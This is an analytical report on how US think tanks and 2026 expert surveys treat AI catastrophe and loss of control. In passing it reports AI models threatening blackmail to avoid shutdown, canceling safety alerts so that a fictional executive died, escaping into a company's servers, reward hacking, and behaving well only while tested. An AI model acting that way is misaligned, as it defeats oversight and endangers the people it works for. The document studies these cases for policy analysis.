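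CFR is a rough comparison because no one from CFR sat on the trust. CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* was also critical, arguing that the episode made American AI riskier for defense contractors to use than open Chinese models. It also blamed Congress for leaving a few men to set the terms of AI in warfare. Kat Duffy of CFR signed the same letter as Feldstein. Fontaine's seat is not needed to explain what CNAS's experts said, since people at CFR reached much the same view without a colleague on the trust. However, CFR has its own links to Anthropic, having invited one of the company's co-founders to speak.

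### Does money change conclusions?

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who describe pressure. In the 2014 New York Times investigation, Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at Brookings' center in Qatar, said he had learned in his job interview that his papers could not criticize the Qatari government, a major donor. Brookings maintained that its scholars were independent. In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks and interviewed people who had worked at such institutes. They found that funding from donors with a stake in nuclear weapons was common and that it limited intellectual freedom, partly through self-censorship. Interviews like these can show that pressure exists, but people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and nuclear policy is an older field than AI policy, with different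 donors.

Some evidence also weighs against a simple link between donors and conclusions. Gregory Allen and the four authors who criticized his case for chip controls all worked at CSIS, with largely the same donors, yet came to opposite conclusions. CNAS takes millions from Pentagon contractors, but its experts attacked a Pentagon decision that those contractors had to carry out. Such cases should be rare if donors dictated conclusions.

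Agreement between donors and the papers they fund is what one would expect if donors mostly choose analysts who already share their views. Suppose five of ten analysts favor strict chip controls, and a foundation that also favors controls funds only those five. Every paper it funds will support controls, even though no analyst changed position to please it. An outsider who compared funded with unfunded papers would find a perfect correlation between funding and support for controls, and might wrongly conclude that the money had influenced the analysts.

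The public debate would still shift, since the five with funding can hire assistants, publish more and brief more officials, while the other five look for different work. Disclosure helps a reader judge a particular paper but does nothing for papers that nobody funded. Hiring works the same way, because an institute that wants access will choose former officials whose views are acceptable to the people in power or their likely successors.

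Researchers could follow the same analysts before and after a grant or appointment to see whether it influenced their positions or they already held them. At CNAS, for example, analysts were already proposing tighter control of chips in early 2024, more than a year before Fontaine joined Anthropic's trust, so his appointment cannot have caused that view. This comparison can't show whether Open Philanthropy influenced them, because it was already funding the project by then.

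## What the institutes have published on catastrophe and loss of control

Several of these institutes have donors or leaders with ties to people who take the risks of advanced AI very seriously. Their reports vary widely in how much attention they give those risks. The reports can be compared by whether the author omits loss of control, lists it among other dangers, analyzes how it might happen or why it matters, or recommends something meant to deal with it. The last matters most to officials, who usually work from the recommendations.

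Two texts nearly omit loss of control. SCSP's 2025 memo on AGI did not discuss what to do if an American system escaped control, and the Atlantic Council's commission never used the phrase "loss of control".

### A scale for disasters

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote *Catalyzing Crisis*, which CNAS published in June 2024, because they thought public debate about AI's dangers covered only present-day bias and discrimination and possible human extinction in the future. They wanted officials to consider the risks between those extremes. Their scale has four levels, defined by who can respond: emergencies, which local authorities can manage; disasters, which regional authorities can manage; and, above those, catastrophic and existential risks.

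Drexel and Withers focused on catastrophes rather than extinction because they found catastrophes less speculative and thought the AI abilities needed to cause them would arrive sooner. Many of these catastrophes were also new versions of dangers that U.S. policymakers already worked on, such as nuclear escalation, biological attacks and financial collapse.

The scale suits a flood or a market crash better than a danger that grows. If an AI agent escaped from a company, it would at first be that company's emergency, and nobody could tell yet which level it would reach. An official who set existential risks aside as too speculative might therefore overlook the early stage of one. This may matter little in practice, since better testing would help against both existential and lesser risks.

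The two authors sorted the causes of AI catastrophes into four "dimensions" of AI safety, covering 22 issues. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Dimension | Some of the issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Dangerous abilities, including some that appear unexpectedly | A chemistry model turns out to be good at designing toxins |
| Technical safety challenges | Misalignment, loss of control, poor performance in unfamiliar conditions | A system that runs a power grid misreads a storm unlike any in its training data |
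| Integration into complex systems | Too much trust, lost human skills, parts so closely linked that failures spread | Operators no longer know how to balance the grid by hand |
| Conditions of development | Competitive pressure, weak safety cultures, too little safety research | The system's supplier skipped tests to beat a rival |

The three grid examples could all belong to one accident. Drexel and Withers thought catastrophes were most likely when such problems occurred together.

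The report outlines how each of the 22 issues, including loss of control, could contribute to a catastrophe. None of its recommendations is specifically about loss of control. The closest is to support better testing of general-purpose models.

### Would a catastrophe start in China?

*Catalyzing Crisis* says that perhaps the most underappreciated feature of AI catastrophes is the "outsized likelihood" that they will originate in China. Drexel and Withers reasoned that the Communist Party is speeding up AI development, has a record of mismanaging crises, and censors information about accidents. An earlier article, which CNAS reposted from Foreign Affairs (2023), said Beijing's use of AI to persecute the Uyghurs was already a catastrophe. That abuse is grave but deliberate, so it is little help in predicting accidents.

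"Outsized" could mean that China is more dangerous than its share of the world's AI would suggest, or that a catastrophe is more likely to start there than anywhere else. The second claim needs much stronger evidence. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) puts 74.4% of the world's compute in the United States, which leaves China with at most 25.6%. If danger rose in proportion to compute, each Chinese chip would have to be about three times as dangerous as an American one for a catastrophe to be equally likely to start in either country.

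The three reasons also affect accidents differently. Haste makes accidents more likely, but American companies are in a hurry too. Poor crisis management mostly makes an accident worse once it has begun. Censorship can do both, because it can keep engineers from hearing about failures and learning from them.

Where an AI catastrophe is most likely to start probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than aim for AGI. If he is right, China may be a likely place for AI to fail in a power grid or a hospital network, while the most advanced systems, which would be the hardest to control, are more likely to be American.

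*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS, discusses the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models, the first publicly known case of its kind. That accident was American, but a Chinese company might have kept a similar one secret. Censorship therefore makes the claim about China hard to prove or disprove from the public record of accidents. In a 2025 article for Just Security, Egan and Cole Salvador had already warned that the United States must avoid an AI "Chernobyl moment" of its own.

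Drexel and Withers argue reasonably that rapid adoption of AI makes China prone to accidents. Their case that China is the most likely source of a system that escapes control is weak. Their advice that the United States become more resilient to catastrophes abroad would be useful whether or not they are right about China.

### Risk management for a pro-innovation White House

By November 2025 the Trump administration had made clear that it preferred innovation to regulation. Egan and her co-authors wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* with that in mind. They argued that managing risk protects America's lead in AI, because one serious accident could turn the public against the technology and lead to much harsher rules. Founders Pledge, a charity, funded the report.

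Their main precedent is nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. They estimated that if nuclear energy had powered the entire world in 2024, accidents and pollution would have caused about 5,300 deaths, compared with 4.4 million if coal had powered it.

Three Mile Island, however, is an awkward example for their argument. By their own account, the accident killed nobody and the reactor's containment worked as designed, yet the public still turned against nuclear power. Good safeguards may therefore prevent deaths without preventing a backlash. Aviation is a better example, because early airline leaders asked for federal safety rules so that passengers would trust flying, and the industry grew enormously under a single regulator. Egan and her co-authors acknowledged, though, that aircraft fail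 in clearer and more observable ways than AI does.

In 2024 Withers and Drexel wrote that current AI did not yet obviously change catastrophic risk in any one field. Seventeen months later, Withers and his new co-authors wrote that the risks of AI's dual uses were "no longer theoretical". OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting skills that could be misused. Most virologists surveyed had not expected a model to surpass a top team until after 2030.

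The recommendations are meant to build three abilities in the federal government:

- Noticing new dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would lead federal work on AI risk and get enough money to do it. Congress would give whistleblowers at AI companies more protection.
- Changing policy quickly. A working group led by the National Security Council and the White House science office would prepare plans for particular scenarios and report regularly to Congress.
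- Responding to accidents. Agencies and companies would rehearse together and review each incident afterward. Officials would also discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

The boldest measure is for officials to draw up a plan to make companies share information and test for dangerous capabilities, for use if voluntary cooperation proved inadequate. By then there were signs that it might. Google had promised in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing even a brief document on the model, and the fuller safety evaluation came more than a month after release. A plan kept in reserve is probably as much as this White House would accept, but it would take time to put into force, and companies would keep releasing models in the meantime.

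Egan and her co-authors listed "potential loss of control" in their introduction, after cyberattacks and biological risks, but none of their nine recommendations is specific to it. CAISI could test for it and an exercise could include it, but agencies could carry out all nine recommendations without ever rehearsing a model's escape. None of the measures would give an agency the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

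### Loss of control as part of a rivalry

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS gave loss of control a more prominent place. He proposed five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the world's information
3. new military capabilities
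4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. the political effects that follow

The fourth, loss of control, fits poorly with the other three. Growth, propaganda and weapons can help one country at the other's expense, but a system that escaped could harm both. A limited failure might weaken only the country where it happened, but a framework that counts gains and losses between two rivals is likely to understate the damage from a larger one.

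He then described four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warned that the phases might blur if AGI arrived gradually or out of sight. That is a serious problem for his advice, since Washington would need to know that China was on the cusp before deciding whether to intervene. Stokes recommended tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, though counting Chinese data centers can show what China might be able to build but not how close it is to AGI.

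Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on possible interventions, from sabotage by infiltrators or hackers to bombing data centers with conventional munitions. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, from the French technology site Developpez. These options resemble those Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected great powers to use against each other.

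Stokes also advised the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China got it first, though he expected the push toward AGI to increase the risk of conflict or disaster. The two positions may be compatible. If only China had AGI, Washington might feel strong pressure to attack, and stealing a copy could relieve that pressure without a war. A government that expected its secrets to be stolen would also gain less by rushing to build AGI.

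However, following this advice could increase the risk of losing control, which Stokes also warns about. Suppose the Chinese system sometimes pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they have learned to recognize and stop this behavior. American engineers working from stolen files might not know about the problem, and they would be in a hurry to catch up. The system could then escape from either country, with weaker supervision in the United States. None of Stokes's nine recommendations calls for isolating and testing anything the United States steals before using it. The closest he comes to addressing loss of control is recommending that Washington put AGI on the agenda of its talks with allies and China.

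Other people at CNAS have been more cautious. A 2025 commentary from The Dispatch, which CNAS reposted, described a debate ranging from a Manhattan Project for AGI to military preemption. It urged humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible.

### The case for worrying about other things first

Carnegie and Brookings have both published arguments against focusing on superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, saw AI as one more stage in the long growth in the use of math and data in daily life. He thought predictions of superintelligence extended a recent trend that might end when developers ran short of data, chips or money.

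His strongest argument, which does not depend on that forecast, is that attention is limited, so a company can avoid questions about the products it sells by talking about the ones it might build. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available. He also noted that the licensing scheme Sam Altman had proposed to Congress would not cover existing models.

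The forecast itself has held up less well. O'Shaughnessy doubted that companies could sustain their rising costs, but two years later Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in a single year, according to Egan and her co-authors.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes misalignment more seriously. In one of its examples, developers trained an AI agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, and the agent learned to drive in circles collecting them and never finished the race. A generally intelligent system with a badly specified goal could do far more damage, especially if it worked out that it had to stay switched on to reach the goal. The article nevertheless recommends spending most time and money on more urgent harms, because general intelligence seemed remote. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents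 were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician.

That judgment was soon out of date. In the same month, as Egan and colleagues point out, a Google system reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, a result that forecasters in 2022 had given at most an 8.6% chance. By 2026 employees of leading AI companies were asking the government to help pace automated AI development. The article also says that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on misalignment. Without its assumption that there is plenty of time, the article's reasoning supports treating misalignment as urgent.

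Brookings disclosed that Meta is one of its donors, and the article praises the views of Yann LeCun, whom it identifies as Meta's chief AI scientist. The donation need not explain the praise, because LeCun's doubts about current methods were common among AI researchers, including many with no connection to Meta.

### If-then commitments

Carnegie published a way around this disagreement in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed that AI developers make *if-then commitments*. If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, then the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and it delays the model until they are ready. A commitment about biological weapons might work like this:

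1. The company names the danger, which is that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
2. It chooses a test. For example, novices attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty with the model's help. The company sets the alarm somewhat below the dangerous level, in case the model turns out to be more capable than the test suggests.
3. It says in advance which safeguards it would need, such as filters that expert testers cannot get around and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model.
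4. If the model sets off the alarm and the safeguards are not ready, the company waits.

People who disagree about the future can agree to such a rule, because a skeptic who expects the "if" never to happen gives up very little by accepting the "then". The approach also partly answers O'Shaughnessy's objection to burdensome policies against speculative dangers, since most of the burden comes only once there is evidence of the danger.

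Egan and her co-authors report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks led both companies to add biosecurity safeguards to their newest models in 2025. They also point out that these frameworks are voluntary and become more expensive to follow as models gain dangerous abilities. A company that is losing ground to a rival can rewrite its commitment.

If-then commitments are harder to apply to loss of control, because they can address it only as far as someone can measure the abilities and tendencies behind it. Testers can find out what a model knows about viruses by asking it, but a model capable of evading its operators might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over, which would make a good result ambiguous.

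### Who would respond if a system escaped

Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations was far more alarmed than the Carnegie and Brookings skeptics. His *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, published in April 2026, uses "crisis of control" to cover two dangers. One is that malicious people could use AI to make chemical, biological and cyber weapons. The other is that models themselves deceive people and try to escape control. The first is misuse, which calls for different remedies from the second. For example, checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist, but it wouldn't keep a model from deceiving its developer.

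For the second danger, Goldstein relied on tests reported by companies and safety researchers. In one, an Anthropic model facing shutdown threatened to reveal an extramarital affair. In another, many of the sixteen models tested canceled safety alerts and left a fictional executive to die. Researchers had designed these situations to see whether models would misbehave, so the results are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The OpenAI escape three months later was better evidence, because the models broke into another company's real servers.

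Goldstein, a former managing director of a technology investment firm, expected Washington to stay deadlocked for years. He therefore wanted the leading AI companies to form a coalition with common rules for testing, reporting and security, and to pay for an independent research body that they could not censor. He also suggested that companies might lead a new kind of arms control. He admitted that the plan was unlikely to succeed.

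His complaint that the industry is now allowed "to grade its own homework" also applies to much of this plan. Common tests would make it easier to compare companies, but the companies would still decide what counts as passing. The independent research body is more promising, provided it can publish results its funders dislike. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute, instead asked for stronger federal oversight in 2026.

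RAND has produced the most practical work on the subject. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treated an escape as an emergency that governments and companies should plan for, and found gaps at every stage of the response:

| Stage | Gap | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Experts do not agree on the warning signs, and models may behave differently in tests | A shared definition, better benchmarks and tracking of compute |
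| Escalation | No clear threshold says when an incident becomes an emergency | Agreed procedures, regular exercises and possibly mandatory reporting |
| Containment | Ordinary security tools may fail, especially if the AI has already gained control of resources | Fast, flexible measures and more research |

The threshold may be the most useful of these. Suppose an engineer finds that a model has copied itself to a rented server. Without a rule, the engineer must decide whether to treat this as a software bug or report it to the government, and the employer has good reasons to prefer the former. A rule that any copy outside the company's control must be reported to the authorities would settle the question in advance. The plan is weakest at the last stage, because Somani and her co-authors concluded that containing such a system requires advances in technical safety, and reporting it quickly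 does little good if nobody knows how to stop it.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Loss of control is | What the recommendations would do |
|---|---|---|
| *Catalyzing Crisis* | Analyzed | Improve testing of general-purpose models |
| *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* | Listed | Improve monitoring and incident response in general |
| *Superpowers and AGI* | Analyzed | Put AGI on the diplomatic agenda |
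| O'Shaughnessy | Listed, as speculative | Concentrate on existing problems |
| Brookings | Analyzed | Continue research but put urgent harms first |
| Goldstein | Acted on | Have companies test, report and do research together |
| Somani and colleagues | Acted on | Set definitions, thresholds and containment plans |

Karnofsky's scheme belongs with the texts that act on loss of control only where a developer makes it one of the "ifs".

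The comparison measures attention rather than quality. Brookings explains how a misaligned system might become dangerous more clearly than Goldstein does, though Goldstein recommends more. The CNAS results are still surprising, because loss of control is one of the stated subjects of its AI project. Its three reports mention the danger, and two analyze it, but they rely on general-purpose measures to address it. Most of the European institutes' work on AI and security deals with error and overreliance instead. The main exception is RUSI's commentary in favor of banning superintelligence.

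### Does a security framing feed the race?

O'Shaughnessy made an early version of a criticism that now applies to much of this work. He wrote that presenting superintelligence as a security problem moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, which tend to focus on great-power competition and leave out the civil society groups that know most about AI's effects on civil rights. He also feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence would push officials toward more extreme restrictions on China's access to chips.

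The charge has since grown more serious. If analysts tell officials that a technology is dangerous and decisive, they are likely to ask who will get it first. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* sets out a strategy for reaching AGI first, in which export controls hold China back while investment at home and partnerships abroad "catapult the United States toward" it. But if AGI's makers might lose control of it, reaching it sooner leaves less time to learn how to prevent that. Even *Catalyzing Crisis*, a report about risk, tells officials not to dwell on worst cases at the expense of pioneering the technology.

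Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, described two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers, with only financial and physical limits to slow them. This gives defenders of the security institutes a partial answer, because companies have strong commercial reasons to compete and would probably be racing even if no think tank had ever called AI a security issue.

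Security analysts have also made some of the best arguments against a race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argued that an all-out race endangers American security. They traced this danger to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on how nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War, they proposed making the AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough also has less reason to rush or to bomb data centers.

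In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, who leads the American team in the Brookings dialogue, wrote that the United States and China are not on the same path, so there is no single finish line. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how competition for AGI could affect stability.

Security agencies also know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess its models for nuclear risks, which a company could not do well alone. And some precautions make sense whoever is ahead. Participants in a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 looked for such "no-regrets" steps against misuse and loss of control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

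The critics are therefore wrong to blame the security framing itself, but their charge is fair against some of the texts, depending on whom the recommendations would restrain. Washington can do far more to keep an American system from escaping than to contain a Chinese one, and Americans would have as much to fear from either. Somani and her co-authors would place duties on developers in any country. Egan and her co-authors would plan for mandatory tests of American models but hold them in reserve. Stokes directed many of his recommendations at China and none specifically at the safety of American systems, so a government that followed his advice could be better prepared to stop a rival or steal from it than to control its own AI.

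## What surveys of security and foreign-policy experts show

The institutes' reports show what analysts recommend, and two surveys from 2026 give some idea of how worried the reports' readers are. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, surveyed people with national security experience, most of them current or former US officials. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed its own members and people at partner institutes abroad.

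### Who answered IST's survey

IST invited 350 people to take its survey, finding them through professional networks and suggestions from other respondents. Of these, 111 completed it between 30 April and 15 July 2026, according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered each respondent $150. Sixteen answered in an interview instead of online.

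About 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of this group had served in the Pentagon and more than a third in the State Department. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Nearly all respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. The funder had published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts.

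### The main results

IST's report does not include the full questionnaire, so the table follows its descriptions of the questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| The top three threats from AI to US national security | Adversarial misuse 72%, automated disinformation 51%, security flaws in AI systems 39%, humans gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| The year AGI-like systems will emerge | Median 2032; 80% expected them by 2035 |
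| The probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%; 87% said at least 10% |
| The probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
| The probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
| How much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

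Answers on human control clustered at both ends of the scale. A quarter of respondents gave 15% or less and another quarter gave 75% or more, so few respondents may hold a view close to the median of 33%.

IST has also misreported that figure. Half of respondents put the chance that AI would escape human control within ten years at about one in three or higher. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), the press release for the survey, instead states that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. At the launch event, the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that it would, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), but a median of one in three does not support that.

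### How the answers fit together

The results look inconsistent. The typical respondent gave loss of control a one-in-three chance, but only 40% gave a catastrophe at least a 5% chance, and far more respondents chose misuse as a top threat than chose ceding agency.

The meaning of the answers depends heavily on what respondents understood by AI "outside human control". In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology describes the scenario as a loss of control "with no way to regain it". If the question included those words, it ruled out an agent that escapes for a few days before engineers shut it down. Respondents could still have imagined anything from a program that spreads across the internet as a permanent nuisance to a system that runs a country's economy.

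Suppose someone put the chance of permanently losing control of an AI system at 33% and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. Even if loss of control were the only possible cause of a catastrophe, at most one loss of control in eleven could lead to 10 million deaths by 2050. This person must think that people would usually avoid disaster on that scale after losing control, which is coherent but makes the 33% less alarming than it sounds.

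The ranking of threats shows respondents' relative priorities, not how likely they think each threat is. Respondents could choose only three, so a threat they would have placed fourth counted the same as one they dismissed. An official who thinks misuse is almost certain and loss of control has a one-in-three chance can consistently rank misuse first. IST's example of misuse was AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, which security officials already work on.

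The answer "Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" is also narrower than loss of control, because it describes only the passive kind and does not clearly cover a model that breaks out of a test. The 39% who chose it are therefore not necessarily all the respondents who worry about loss of control.

In IST's survey, only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they find acceptable. Of those 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. IST's most dramatic finding, that 61% put the risk at or above their limit, therefore describes about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who completed the survey.

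The 16% who chose the same range for the risk they estimated and the risk they would accept are ambiguous, because someone in that group might put the risk at 2% and accept 4%. Excluding them leaves about 25 people who clearly thought the risk was too high. In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, who is also a fellow at CNAS, wrote of "a majority of respondents" without mentioning that half the sample was missing from the comparison.

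Respondents were more divided on what to do. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is close to what many people mean by AGI. Respondents considered testing the most effective protection against catastrophe and international coordination the least effective. Several of the institutes' reports also rely on testing.

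### Which way the sample leans

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent security professionals in general. They think it probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue and share IST's interests. Two-thirds of the people IST invited did not complete the survey, and officials who don't take superintelligence seriously had little reason to spend 50 minutes on it. All the respondents were based in the United States.

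The paper also warns that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favor those near the top, and that people may give more socially acceptable answers in an interview. Some results come from very small groups. For example, only 42 people answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

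The way the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recruited respondents probably makes the survey overstate concern about extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's involvement may also inflate it, mainly through the choice of questions. *AI Risk Barometer*, the IST page that announced the project, already named catastrophic loss of control and policymakers' appetite for risk as subjects. People who have to put a number on a catastrophe may give it more weight than they would have unprompted.

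Two other influences probably work in the opposite direction, lowering the figures for loss of control. Security professionals spend their careers thinking about adversaries, so misuse may seem more pressing to them than a system that acts on its own. The survey also closed too early to reflect the summer's incidents. From 21 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed cases in which models under test acted outside their limits on real computer systems, according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Respondents might give higher figures today.

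A rough comparison with a separate survey suggests that IST's respondents were not unusually worried about mass deaths compared with AI experts. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate for 2050 of 1% if AI advances slowly and 5% if it advances rapidly. Such a catastrophe would kill over 800 million people, about 80 times IST's threshold, so the chance of one that passes IST's lower threshold must be at least as high.

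### CFR's survey of foreign-policy experts

CFR surveyed experts about power and rules in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that CFR collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, 237 of which covered every section. CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project, according to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*.

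This sample was not representative either. Among those who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America, 41% were 65 or older and 43% worked for companies, including 10% at AI labs or infrastructure firms.

The respondents' ages affected at least one result. Overall, 54% expected the ability to build frontier models to spread to dozens of actors, and 46% expected a few actors to keep it. But only 32% of the 95 respondents aged 65 or older expected a few actors to keep it, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. Excluding the oldest group would reverse the result, because about 57% of the other respondents expected a few actors to keep the ability.

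Respondents agreed more about international rules. They placed their forecasts on a scale from a competing framework in each major country to common, enforced rules in all of them. More than 80% chose the fragmented side, though not usually the extreme. The median was 29, where 100 means fully coherent rules. Some of this pessimism may have little to do with AI, since 63% of the strategists surveyed for the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* expected the world to be worse off in ten years.

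Only 5% of respondents to the CFR survey expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI by 2035. CFR asked about institutions "in different countries" as a group, so the result does not show how respondents rate US institutions against those of China or the EU. Respondents could also choose a neutral option, so the other 95% did not all predict failure.

CFR's survey listed seven events and asked respondents how much each would change their estimates if it happened within three years. It did not ask which event was most likely. Brandt and Segal's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, therefore goes beyond the survey question when it states that more than 70% of respondents saw a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

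More than 70% of respondents said that a serious accident or security incident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding treaty. Respondents could believe this without expecting an incident or a treaty to happen.

The result suggests that most respondents think governments would react to an accident by cooperating. The summer of 2026 was a poor test of that belief, because Washington and Beijing had already agreed to hold talks on AI before the summer's disclosures.

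CFR asked no general question about AI escaping human control. The closest it came was a question about what could escalate a conflict, which included autonomous weapons acting "without adequate human control" as an option.

### How far the results apply to think tanks

Think-tank staff are only part of each sample. About 11% of the CFR respondents who named their sector, or roughly 25 people, worked at a think tank or policy institute. IST describes its respondents' government careers and expertise but does not report how many now work at think tanks, though some of the former officials it surveyed probably do. Neither organization published separate results for think-tank staff.

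The surveys are more useful as evidence about the people think tanks write for and hire. Most of IST's respondents gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, so some officials would probably listen to an analyst who raised the subject, at least among those who already work on AI. This weakens the explanation that the institutes make few specific recommendations on loss of control because officials would dismiss them. But the same respondents put misuse first, so analysts may be writing about what their readers consider most urgent.

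The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that experts support mandatory regulation when they are anonymous but rarely call for it in public. It reports that 93% of those who answered the cybersecurity section of its survey favored mandatory rules. But only 42 people answered that section, and the 93% combines three kinds of standards. Only 26% chose the option that the report describes as mandatory. To find out whether think-tank analysts are more worried than their publications suggest, researchers would need to survey them and compare each person's answers with their published work.

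One survey did question think tanks directly, and ITIF's *Balancing Optimism With Anxiety* reports that they were highly positive about technological change overall. They could hold that view and still fear losing control of advanced AI.

The questionnaires themselves are better evidence of what the two institutes consider important. IST, using money from a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked experts to estimate the odds of loss of control, mass death and extinction. CFR asked who would hold power, write the rules and get the economic gains. Experts could rank or rate only the items each institute listed, which partly explains why the two surveys differ so much on what worries them.
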